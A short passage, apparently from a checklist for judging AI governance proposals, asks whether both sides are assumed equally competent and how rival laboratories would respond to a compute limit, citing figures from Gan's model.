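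4. **Are both sides equally well governed?** A quick test is to swap the assumptions about competence. If the case for one project disappears once its managers are as careless as the companies they replace, it was mostly a case for better managers.

5. **How would rivals respond?** In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common limit, the other two slow down only partly, from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if the limit binds all three. A claim that assumed the other two would follow would greatly overstate the benefit, and one that ignored their response would slightly understate it.
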